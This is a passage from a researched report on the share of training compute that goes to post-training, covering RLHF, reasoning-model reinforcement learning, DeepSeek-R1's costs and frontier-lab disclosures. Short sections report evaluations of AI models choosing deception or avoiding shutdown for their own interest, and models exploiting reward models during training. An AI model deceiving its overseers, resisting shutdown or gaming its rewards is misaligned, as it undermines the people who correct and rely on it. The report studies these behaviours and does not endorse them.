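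This test makes the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model always continues from text the post-trained model has written. On its own, the base model might have repeated the question instead of answering it. If 7.8% of tokens fall outside the base model's top three predictions, a 200-token answer contains about 16 of them, and a few early ones can determine whether the model answers the question.

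A second experiment by Lin and colleagues avoids this problem. They did no further training on the base model and instead put general instructions and three examples in a suitable style before each prompt. With strong base models, the answers matched or beat those from the developers' own post-trained versions, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. This took no training compute, though the model had to process the extra text for each prompt. It is better evidence that the base model already had the ability to answer, since three examples can hardly teach a model what it needs to know for 1,000 different questions.

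OpenAI made a similar comparison for GPT-4, using the multiple-choice parts of the exams it gave the model. The base model averaged 73.7% and the version after RLHF averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed the model's capability. Scores on individual exams changed more, rising from 57.5% to 67.5% on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination and falling from 91.4% to 86.2% on SAT mathematics. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a 12-point gain on a 60-question chemistry exam amounts to seven more correct answers.

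OpenAI left out free-response questions because the base model would have been worse at following the instructions. That was reasonable for measuring knowledge, but it removed the tasks where post-training was most likely to help.

### Tasks with right answers

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx objected that earlier studies had mostly tested chat, where style matters a lot. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on growing sets of examples for mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy kept rising as a power law in the number of examples, up to the largest sets, which had 2,700 to 15,000 examples.

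They also used GPT-4o to sort the mistakes by type. Formatting errors nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling.

Another comparison casts doubt on the evidence from human preference. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, given LIMA's instructions for judging answers, preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24% of the time. The result shows that a judge can strongly prefer a model with a pleasant style even when it solves far fewer problems, though a careful human judge would probably have noticed more of the wrong answers.

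Post-training can also add facts, as one would expect given that SFT and pretraining minimize the same loss. The team fine-tuned models on 100 news events from after Llama 3's training data ended. This raised the base model's accuracy on direct questions about the events from 8% to 65%. A model that had first practiced multi-step questions reached 81%, and was also better at combining the new facts with old ones (55% against 37%).

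None of this required much compute. Three passes over 7,500 mathematics problems of about 200 tokens each come to 4.5 million tokens, or 0.00003% of the 15 trillion on which Meta pretrained Llama 3. Even with such a small share of compute, post-training could therefore have taught models new abilities or only drawn out ones they already had.

### Gains measured in pretraining compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) asked how much additional pretraining would improve a model as much as a change that takes little compute. They call their measure the compute-equivalent gain. If a model pretrained with compute C improves after such a change, and an unchanged model would need pretraining compute C′ to perform as well, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the change improved performance on a given task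 as much as using five times the pretraining compute.

They worked this out from other researchers' published results. Most of the changes they studied had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. The fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the pretraining compute.

Schick and colleagues fine-tuned Toolformer, a model of about 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the pretraining compute. The model then outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much compute to pretrain, so fine-tuning improved performance on those tasks more than a 20-fold increase in pretraining compute would have. Translation did not improve significantly, even though the model could call a translation system.

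For InstructGPT, Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions, more than 130 on a few other language tasks, and none on many others. They got the largest number by multiplying the results of two comparisons based on human preference. SFT improved on a well-prompted GPT-3 by more than a 30-fold increase in model size did, and RLHF improved on SFT by more than a 130-fold increase did. But larger versions of GPT-3 were not much better at following instructions, so almost any method that worked would have shown a very large gain by this measure. Davidson and colleagues call the figure overly optimistic because the training directly optimized human preference.

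Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT's post-training used 0.31% as much compute as its pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues' figures give 1.8%, mainly because they include the pretraining mix, which Davidson and colleagues did not count.

Their results are good evidence that a little post-training can improve performance on particular tasks as much as a lot of pretraining, but weaker evidence about where the ability came from. Asking a model to reason step by step produced a gain above 9 on several tests without any training, so it can only have drawn on what the model could already do. Toolformer's arithmetic improved because a calculator did the arithmetic, but the model had to learn when to call it.

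### Feedback before post-training

If a model learns most of its behavior in pretraining, it also learns bad behavior there, and a short final stage may not remove it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested whether feedback works better when used from the start of training. They pretrained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens and tried to reduce offensive text, leaks of personal information and badly formatted Python code.

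Conditional training worked best overall. An automatic scorer labels each sentence or line of code as good or bad, and the model learns to predict the text together with its labels. The model still learns from the bad text, but people start their prompts with the "good" label when they use it. On the offensive-text task, this reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 without hurting performance on other tests.

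Korbak and colleagues also pretrained models normally and then fine-tuned them with the same labels on 330 million or 1.6 billion tokens, a tenth or about half of the full training set. Both amounts are far above one percent, yet these models still produced more offensive text than those trained with labels throughout. In his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak concludes that feedback from the start tends to be more effective than feedback only in fine-tuning. The models were tiny, and the scorer that labeled the training text also graded the results.

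In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on a different kind of behavior. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens of text and varied the content about AI. In one version, about 1% of the tokens came from synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. In the test, each model had to choose between two actions, one of which served an AI's own interests, for example through deception or by avoiding shutdown.

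| Model | Misaligned choices after pretraining | On questions with no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behavior, the model pretrained on ordinary text still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI. The SFT used about 4 billion tokens, 0.7% as many as pretraining, which is a typical ratio for post-training.

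Several details weaken the conclusion that the stage was too small or too late. The synthetic documents totaled 5.5 billion tokens, not much more than the SFT data. Most of the safety examples in post-training covered toxic content and dangerous requests, so they hardly addressed the behavior in the test. Tice and colleagues also got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last 10% of base-model training. After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. The content of the training data seems to have mattered at least as much as its timing, and a post-training set aimed at the same behavior might have closed much of the gap.

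### One attempt or 256

Reasoning models reopened the question, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improved scores in mathematics and programming far more than RLHF had. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the trained models could solve problems that their base models could not. It measured pass@k, the proportion of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem only 1% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of solving it within 256 attempts.

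The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, on competition mathematics. They trained it on 2,000 problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones.

| Steps of reinforcement learning | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
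| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's first-attempt success rate on new problems, while the number of problems it could ever solve fell slightly. Most of that gain came in the first 150 steps, after which the model improved mainly on the problems it was practicing. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in problems with images. Given many attempts at a 30-problem mathematics competition, a trained model solved 19 problems, and its base model solved those 19 and four more.

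Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found at least one fully correct derivation for 24 of 25, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. Training on a stronger model's answers did widen the range of problems a model could solve. They therefore argue that this kind of training teaches something new and that reinforcement learning, as then practiced, did not.

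There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Korbak's thesis treats RLHF with a KL penalty as updating the base model's probabilities on evidence about what people prefer. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a penalty strength of 0.1, the formula behind DPO implies that ideal training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/0.1), or about 22,000. A success rate of one in a thousand would rise to 96%, but a rate of zero would stay at zero. Yue and colleagues trained without the penalty in this experiment, but a similar limit applies because the model can learn only from correct answers it happens to write.

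Yue and colleagues' training runs were also short. A run of 450 steps, with 128 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, produces about 460,000 answers. Even if every answer had reached the 8,192-token limit, the run would have used less than 0.03% of the compute for pretraining on Qwen2.5's 18 trillion tokens. They leave open whether much more training would take a model beyond what its base model can do.

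Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) answered with a longer run in *ProRL*. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that ordinary runs stall after a few hundred steps because the KL penalty for diverging from a fixed copy of the starting model comes to outweigh the reward. ProRL periodically replaces that copy with a recent version of the model so that the model can keep changing. According to *ProRL*, the trained model found strategies that its starting model could not reach "even under extensive sampling."

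The two results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the experiments started from different models. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which describes the same resetting method, training began from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from the outputs of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. Yue and colleagues mostly began their mathematics experiments from models with only pretraining. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) also reports that ProRL's clearest gains were in puzzles made of letters, where the starting model did poorly, and not in mathematics generally. But when the same study trained a model in stages on a family of synthetic problems designed to require new strategies, the model eventually solved all of them. In *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, Nvidia reports that ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of steps and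 that performance sometimes got worse.

Later experiments point to a mix of teaching and drawing out. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Short training mostly taught the model to format its answers properly, and longer training modestly improved its reasoning. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models first learned to solve artificial problems by working forward, backward or both ways. Reinforcement learning then taught models that knew both methods to choose the right one for each problem and use it better. Models that knew only one stopped improving at about 50–60% accuracy on harder problems.

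### Which claims survive

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds up well for how a model answers. A few hundred to a thousand good examples, or even three in a prompt, can make a strong base model converse like an assistant. This helps explain why a small share of compute for post-training was enough for the chatbots of 2022 to 2024, whose users mostly wanted clear and helpful replies.

Post-training can add knowledge or skill. Models learned new facts in fine-tuning, and they kept getting better at mathematics long after they had learned the format. It is less clear how much of the improvement in mathematics was new skill. Raghavendra and colleagues did not report how often the base model would have succeeded in 256 attempts, so some of the gain may have come from more reliably solving problems the model could already solve some of the time. Greater reliability is still a large improvement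 for someone who gets one answer and cannot check it.

The claim that reinforcement learning can never go beyond the base model is also too strong. Yue and colleagues showed that several short runs did not, but sampling can't prove that an ability is absent. A base model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would fail all of 256 attempts about 97% of the time, and a long enough training run could still make that rare success routine. Whether this counts as teaching or drawing out depends partly on definitions, but such training takes far more compute than training a model to sound like an assistant.

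## Reasoning models and the rising share, September 2024 to 2026

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in September 2024, to write a long chain of thought before answering. This kind of training can use far more compute than RLHF, because automatic checks can replace the reward model and each answer runs to thousands of tokens. OpenAI published little about its method. The fullest public account is of DeepSeek-R1, a model released in January 2025 with benchmark scores similar to o1's.

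### Rewards that stay accurate

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe two models. They trained the first, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning directly from DeepSeek-V3's pretrained base model, without SFT. The reward gave equal weight to correct answers and to enclosing the reasoning and the answer in separate markers. For mathematics, the model had to write its final result in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and a program compared it with the known answer. For programming, a compiler ran the model's code on test cases.

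DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining a reward model takes substantial compute. Unlike a reward model, a program that checks whether the answer is 145 remains just as accurate after millions of attempts. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's success rate on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the frozen reference copy with the latest version of the model, a kind of reset that ProRL also used.

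The second model, R1, also had to be helpful and write well, which no program can check. DeepSeek used reward models to judge these qualities, and they limited R1's training much as they had limited the training of earlier chatbots. The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, but the team used preference rewards only in the final 400 because the model began to exploit them in longer runs. This stage raised R1's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model compares answers, from 62.1% to 87.6%. Its AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%.

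Automatic checks can also be wrong. A programming test that misses a bug rewards faulty code. To catch more bugs, DeepSeek had V3 write programs that generate large and awkward inputs, then kept the test cases that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions. The problem grows with the number of tasks. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warns that intensive training amplifies a reward mistake in even one of them. But a developer who finds a faulty test can fix it without collecting thousands of new human comparisons.

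Developers can also reuse problems. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question and went through its questions 1.6 times, which makes about 26 answers per question. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimization, gives each answer the weight

A = (r − m) / s

where r is the answer's reward, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The correct answers then get a weight of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, so training makes the correct ones more likely. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A problem is therefore useful until the model reliably solves it, after which the developer needs a harder one.

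Developers can generate some of those new problems automatically. For a later model, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports more than 1,800 synthetic environments and 85,000 prompts for training agents, which are models that use tools to complete tasks.

### What longer answers cost

The roughly 800,000 examples DeepSeek used for SFT of R1 averaged 5,355 tokens, compared with about 450 for InstructGPT's. Programming examples averaged 7,436 tokens, while general ones, such as creative writing, averaged only 1,420. During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's answers grew longer without any reward for length, because longer reasoning was more often correct. DeepSeek first capped answers at 32,768 tokens, then raised the cap to 65,536 after step 8,200, and both answer length and accuracy jumped.

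Long answers alone can make reinforcement learning use a lot of compute. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so one token of reinforcement learning takes about 3 × 10^11 FLOP by the 8N rule. A developer would need about 111 billion tokens of reinforcement learning to use 1% as much compute as V3's pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens. The table shows how many episodes that is.

| Tokens per episode | FLOP per episode | Episodes that use 1% of V3's pretraining FLOP |
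|---|---|---|
| 300, a short chatbot exchange | 8.9 × 10^13 | 370 million |
| 4,000 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 28 million |
| 8,000 | 2.4 × 10^15 | 14 million |
| 32,768, R1-Zero's first cap | 9.7 × 10^15 | 3.4 million |

The 8N rule underestimates compute for very long answers because it leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each new token to the earlier ones. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that when V3 generates text, attention takes as much arithmetic as the parameters once there are about 5,000 preceding tokens. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, this happens at around 50,000.

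### DeepSeek-R1: the estimate and the correction

When it released R1, DeepSeek did not disclose how much compute the training had used. Epoch AI therefore estimated the compute for R1-Zero by multiplying:

- about 8,000 training steps
- 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers per question
- 4,000 tokens per answer
- 37 billion parameters and 8 FLOP per parameter and token

The result was 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which Epoch AI later described as about 20% of the compute used to pretrain V3. The number of steps and the answer length came from charts in DeepSeek's paper. The numbers of questions and answers came from an earlier DeepSeek project, and Epoch AI called them the biggest source of uncertainty. Epoch AI guessed that all of R1's training after V3's pretraining cost about $1 million.

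DeepSeek published the missing numbers in September 2025, in the peer-reviewed version of its paper in *Nature*. Each step used 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or 512 answers per step, where Epoch AI had assumed 65,536. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero wrote 5.3 million answers, about a hundredth of the 524 million implied by Epoch AI's estimate.

According to the supplement, R1-Zero also took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, R1 took about 80 hours on the same number, and creating the SFT data took 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5.5% of the 2.664 million used to pretrain V3, compared with 0.19% for V3's own post-training. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, in Scientific American, reports that R1 cost $294,000, which matches 147,000 GPU-hours at $2 each.

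These hours rule out Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP for R1-Zero alone. At the H800's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours yield at most 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and all 147,000 GPU-hours yield at most 5.2 × 10^23. Eight-bit arithmetic is twice as fast, but to reach the estimate in R1-Zero's hours, the chips would have had to average about 85% of that higher peak, and reinforcement learning rarely gets near even a quarter of it.

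R1's post-training share was probably around 1% in FLOP, compared with 5.5% in GPU-hours. If R1-Zero's answers averaged 8,000 tokens, which is a guess, the run took 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP by the 10N rule, or 0.5% of V3's pretraining compute. If every answer had reached the cap, it would have taken 2.4%. Both figures leave out attention, which would raise them. A second estimate uses chip time. Assuming the 5–20% utilization that Denain and Wu use for reinforcement learning, all 147,000 GPU-hours come to 0.8–3.2% of the pretraining FLOP.

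At 8,000 tokens per answer, R1-Zero's utilization would have been about 4%, not counting attention. Epoch AI had considered a figure of about 5% and judged it unrealistically low. The chips did far less arithmetic per hour than Epoch AI expected, and the run also needed far less arithmetic in total.

The 5.5% also combines two models, R1-Zero and R1. DeepSeek trained R1 from V3's base model rather than from R1-Zero, starting with a few thousand examples, some of them cleaned-up outputs of R1-Zero. R1's own training took 41,000 GPU-hours, or 1.5% of pretraining. Most other published figures describe only the final training run, so the 1.5% is closer to what they measure, but the 5.5% better reflects the compute used to develop the method.

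With either figure, R1 is weak evidence that post-training had already become a large part of total compute by January 2025. Its post-training share of FLOP was close to InstructGPT's 1.7%, most of which had gone to the pretraining mix. The clearer change was that R1 kept improving over thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, which gave developers a reason to use more compute for it.

### Models that learned from other reasoning models

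Some reasoning models had even lower shares. Nvidia developed Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a 253-billion-parameter model, from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI reports that the model's reinforcement learning took 140,000 H100 GPU-hours. At an assumed 30% utilization, that is 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.4% of the compute Meta used for pretraining. At 5–20% utilization, the share would be 0.07–0.3%.

That is almost the same chip time as DeepSeek used for R1 and R1-Zero together, on chips with the same peak speed. Nvidia's share is much lower mainly because pretraining Llama 3.1 took more than 11 times as many FLOP as pretraining V3. A low share can therefore reflect a large pretraining run as much as a short reinforcement learning run.

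Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, with 14 billion parameters, had a much shorter run of 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and eight answers to each. At roughly 10,000 tokens per answer, this comes to 460 million tokens and about 5 × 10^19 FLOP by the 8N rule. Epoch AI estimates that this was less than 0.01% of pretraining compute. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning involved a similar amount of text, at most 524 million tokens, but spread over 256,000 episodes, compared with 46,000 for Phi-4-reasoning.

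Both models could already reason at length before reinforcement learning began. Nvidia had fine-tuned its model on data generated by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft had used data from OpenAI's o3-mini. Learning from a finished solution takes about 6N FLOP per token. A model that has to find the solution itself uses about 10N FLOP per token of each attempt, including the failed ones. If one attempt in ten succeeds, that is about 100N FLOP for every token of correct solution. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the saving, because the model learns from failed attempts too.

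The published shares leave out the compute that others had already used to make the discovery. Epoch AI therefore doubts that these two models are a good guide to how much compute went into models that advanced the frontier, such as o1 and o3.

### Above 10%, and above 100%

DeepSeek had greatly expanded its post-training by December 2025. For V3.2, it reported a post-training "computational budget exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost." *DeepSeek-V3.2* also lists too little post-training compute as one of three reasons open models were falling behind closed ones.

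The wording does not specify the unit. If the 10% is measured in GPU-hours of V3's original pretraining, the budget was more than 266,000 GPU-hours, at least 1.8 times R1's total. If it is measured in FLOP, the budget was at least 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take about 740,000 GPU-hours at 12.5% utilization, or 28% of V3's pretraining hours. V3.2 also had more pretraining than V3, including a late stage of 944 billion tokens in which the model learned a faster form of attention. Counting such additions as pretraining would raise the 10% threshold.

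Much of the compute went into models that DeepSeek did not release. It trained specialists with large amounts of reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming, logic, and three kinds of agent work. DeepSeek then used these specialists to generate training data for the final model, which went through thousands more steps of reinforcement learning. The reported budget covers the whole post-training framework, so it probably includes the specialists. The 5,000 GPU-hours reported for V3 almost certainly left out similar expert models, and this difference in accounting may explain part of the apparent rise from 0.19% to over 10%.

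When Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, introduced its Composer 1.5 model in February 2026, it said that post-training had used more compute than pretraining the base model. It did not give the amount for either stage, so the high share could reflect a very large reinforcement learning run, a base model pretrained with little compute, or both.

| Model | Date | Post-training compute | Divided by | Post-training share |
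|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, including R1-Zero and SFT data | January 2025 | 147,000 H800 GPU-hours | V3's pretraining GPU-hours | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | January 2025 | 41,000 H800 GPU-hours | V3's pretraining GPU-hours | 1.5% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, reinforcement learning only | 2025 | about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP | Llama 3.1 405B's pretraining FLOP | 0.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 2025 | about 5 × 10^19 FLOP | Phi-4's pretraining FLOP | under 0.01% |
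| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | not disclosed | pretraining cost, unit unclear | over 10% |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | not disclosed | base model's pretraining compute | over 100% |

The shares in the table vary by a factor of more than 10,000 and don't form a single trend. The low ones come from models trained on other models' reasoning. DeepSeek's models allow the most consistent comparison because they share a developer and a base model. Post-training clearly grew from one to the next.

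### What the closed laboratories disclosed

When OpenAI announced o3, it showed a chart in which the model had ten times the training compute of o1, but it did not give the amounts. Epoch AI concludes that the chart counts only reinforcement learning, because an early version of o1 with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute already scored around 25% on AIME. A model with so little training in total would be very unlikely to score that high. If the two models had similar pretraining, post-training's share of the total also rose about tenfold, which could mean from 0.5% to 5% or from 5% to 50%.

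xAI went further in July 2025, when it said that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining. Taken literally, that means a share of around 100%, but xAI published no FLOP count for either stage.

Figures on pretraining loss support the assumption that o1 and o3 had similar pretraining. The loss measures how well a model predicts text, and as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains, it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI published its losses in November 2026, and 机器之心 compares them with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

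| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had much better pretraining than o3 but a lower score. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. Some of it may have come from better fine-tuning data, and reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. The scores show that post-training had become much more productive, but they can't be converted into a share of compute.

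In his January 2025 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains." He said companies were working quickly to raise this to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. The $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported for R1 falls between Amodei's $0.1 million and $1 million. A budget of $1 million is 19% of the $5.3 million that V3's pretraining cost, but 0.5% of the $200 million that Epoch AI guesses for GPT-4.5.

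Anthropic's own reasoning models had not yet reached the scale Amodei predicted. According to a note reproduced by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a month after Amodei's essay, cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so its reinforcement learning can't have cost more than that.

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each used less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases much less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports a clarification on Twitter that this includes reinforcement learning. Because the limit covers pretraining and post-training together, post-training could have used 1% as much compute as pretraining or several times as much.

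The limit does cap the cost of the final reinforcement learning runs. At DeepSeek's price of about $2 million per 10^24 FLOP, 10^26 FLOP would cost $200 million, or $400 million at half the utilization. Reinforcement learning for most of these models therefore probably cost no more than the lower end of the range Amodei had in mind, although experiments and synthetic data could have added much more. The limit may not hold for the largest models, because Anthropic said only "most," as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to the same post. Claude Mythos and Claude Fable could therefore have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

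Anthropic has also begun to publish how it allocates compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). For one week in July, safety work took about 6% of research and development compute and research driven by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These categories describe the purpose of the work or who does it, so either could include both pretraining and post-training, and they don't show the post-training share.

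Future disclosures may be harder to compare if developers change what they do in each stage. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage laboratories to use smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, and even to move next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. The reported post-training share would then rise even if the training itself changed little.

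## What the low starting point meant for later growth

When post-training uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a developer can multiply post-training compute many times before total training compute changes much. If s is the ratio of post-training to pretraining compute, a tenfold increase in post-training multiplies the total by (1 + 10s)/(1 + s). The table starts at s = 1% and keeps pretraining constant.

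| Post-training FLOP as a share of pretraining FLOP | Total training compute, relative to the first row | Effect of the latest tenfold step on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | – |
| 10% | 1.09 | × 1.09 |
| 100% | 1.98 | × 1.8 |
| 1,000% | 10.9 | × 5.5 |
| 10,000% | 100 | × 9.2 |

If post-training starts at 1% of total compute and the rest stays fixed, a tenfold increase in post-training adds 9% to the total. A hundredfold increase roughly doubles the total, and a thousandfold increase multiplies it by about eleven. Beyond that, the total grows almost in proportion to post-training.

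The uncertainty about the one percent figure matters partly because the starting share determines how much post-training could grow before it used as much compute as pretraining. A share of 1% leaves room for 100-fold growth, while a share of 0.1%, about where DeepSeek-V3 was, leaves room for 1,000-fold growth. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning alone used at most 0.3% of pretraining compute, so it could grow more than 300-fold.

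Post-training had less room to grow when measured by cost instead of FLOP. If reinforcement learning runs at half the utilization of pretraining, 1% of the FLOP takes 2% of the GPU-hours. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning then raises the total cost by 18%, and a hundredfold increase nearly triples it.

### What the extra compute bought

Epoch AI estimated how many times more pretraining compute a model would need to match the benefit of reasoning training. Davidson and colleagues had applied this measure, called compute-equivalent gain, to earlier methods. Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models. It used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute a model without reasoning training would need to match o1, then divided that by GPT-4o's actual training compute. The result was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of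 PhD-level science questions. Results for other tests and for Anthropic's Claude models ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

In a later article written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI guesses that o1's reasoning training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Matching o1's gain on this test through pretraining alone would have taken nine times as much pretraining compute, an increase of 800%. If that guess is right, one FLOP of reasoning training improved the result as much as at least 80 FLOP of extra pretraining.

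Part of that gain came from longer answers, which use compute every time someone asks a question. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and attributes the gain about equally to training and to longer thinking. Since such gains multiply, a tenfold total would mean a factor of about three from each, and the ratio of 80 would fall to around 20. Training's share may be smaller still, because even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor.

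The estimates also depend on guesses about which earlier model each reasoning model was built on. The gain was uneven across benchmarks. About a tenth of those Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and a test of creative writing and one of guessing where a photograph was taken showed very little. This training works best when answers are easy to check, as they are on most benchmarks, so the average benchmark gain probably overstates the gain on ordinary work.

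Jared Kaplan's December 2026 comparison avoids the fitted curve by looking at models with nearly equal pretraining loss. In one case, scores on Anthropic's capability index rose 22 points from GPT-4o through o1 to o3. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update (informally called 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. The larger increase came with 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model.

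Equal loss suggests that the improvement came from post-training or longer answers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the two companies measure loss on different data and that Anthropic tested the two sets of models under different settings. Comparisons within one company are therefore more reliable than comparisons between the two.

### The forecast that growth would meet a limit

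In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that if the compute used for reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, as it had from o1 to o3, it would catch up with the largest training runs of any kind, which then used a little over 10^26 FLOP, perhaps within a year. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. Josh You thought progress in reasoning models might slow down too.

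The forecast started from an estimate that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which turned out to be too high. If that compute grew tenfold every three to five months, it would catch up with a frontier of 10^26 FLOP, itself growing fourfold a year, in 8 to 15 months. DeepSeek's later figures point to something more like 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP for R1-Zero, which would lengthen the catch-up time to 13 to 25 months and put the date between mid-2026 and mid-2027. The forecast did note that o1 and o3 might have used much more compute than R1, in which case the original dates could still be about right.

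At least one developer seems to have been ahead of the forecast, since xAI reported equal compute for Grok 4's two training stages only two months later. Cursor's Composer 1.5 is weaker support because the forecast was about the industry's largest runs. The ceiling of 10^26 FLOP on most of Anthropic's 2026 models covers both stages, so reinforcement learning for those models cannot have used more compute than the biggest runs of early 2025.

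The possible slowdown in progress didn't happen. Claude models gained 10.5 points on Anthropic's index in the eight months up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By late 2026 the best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 179.4. That was a further gain of 39 points in under two years, a faster rate than before. You had written that improvement might continue if it had come from better data and algorithms. No leading developer publishes its reinforcement learning compute, so whether growth in that compute slowed is unknown.

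### Ord's argument that the cheap increase happened once

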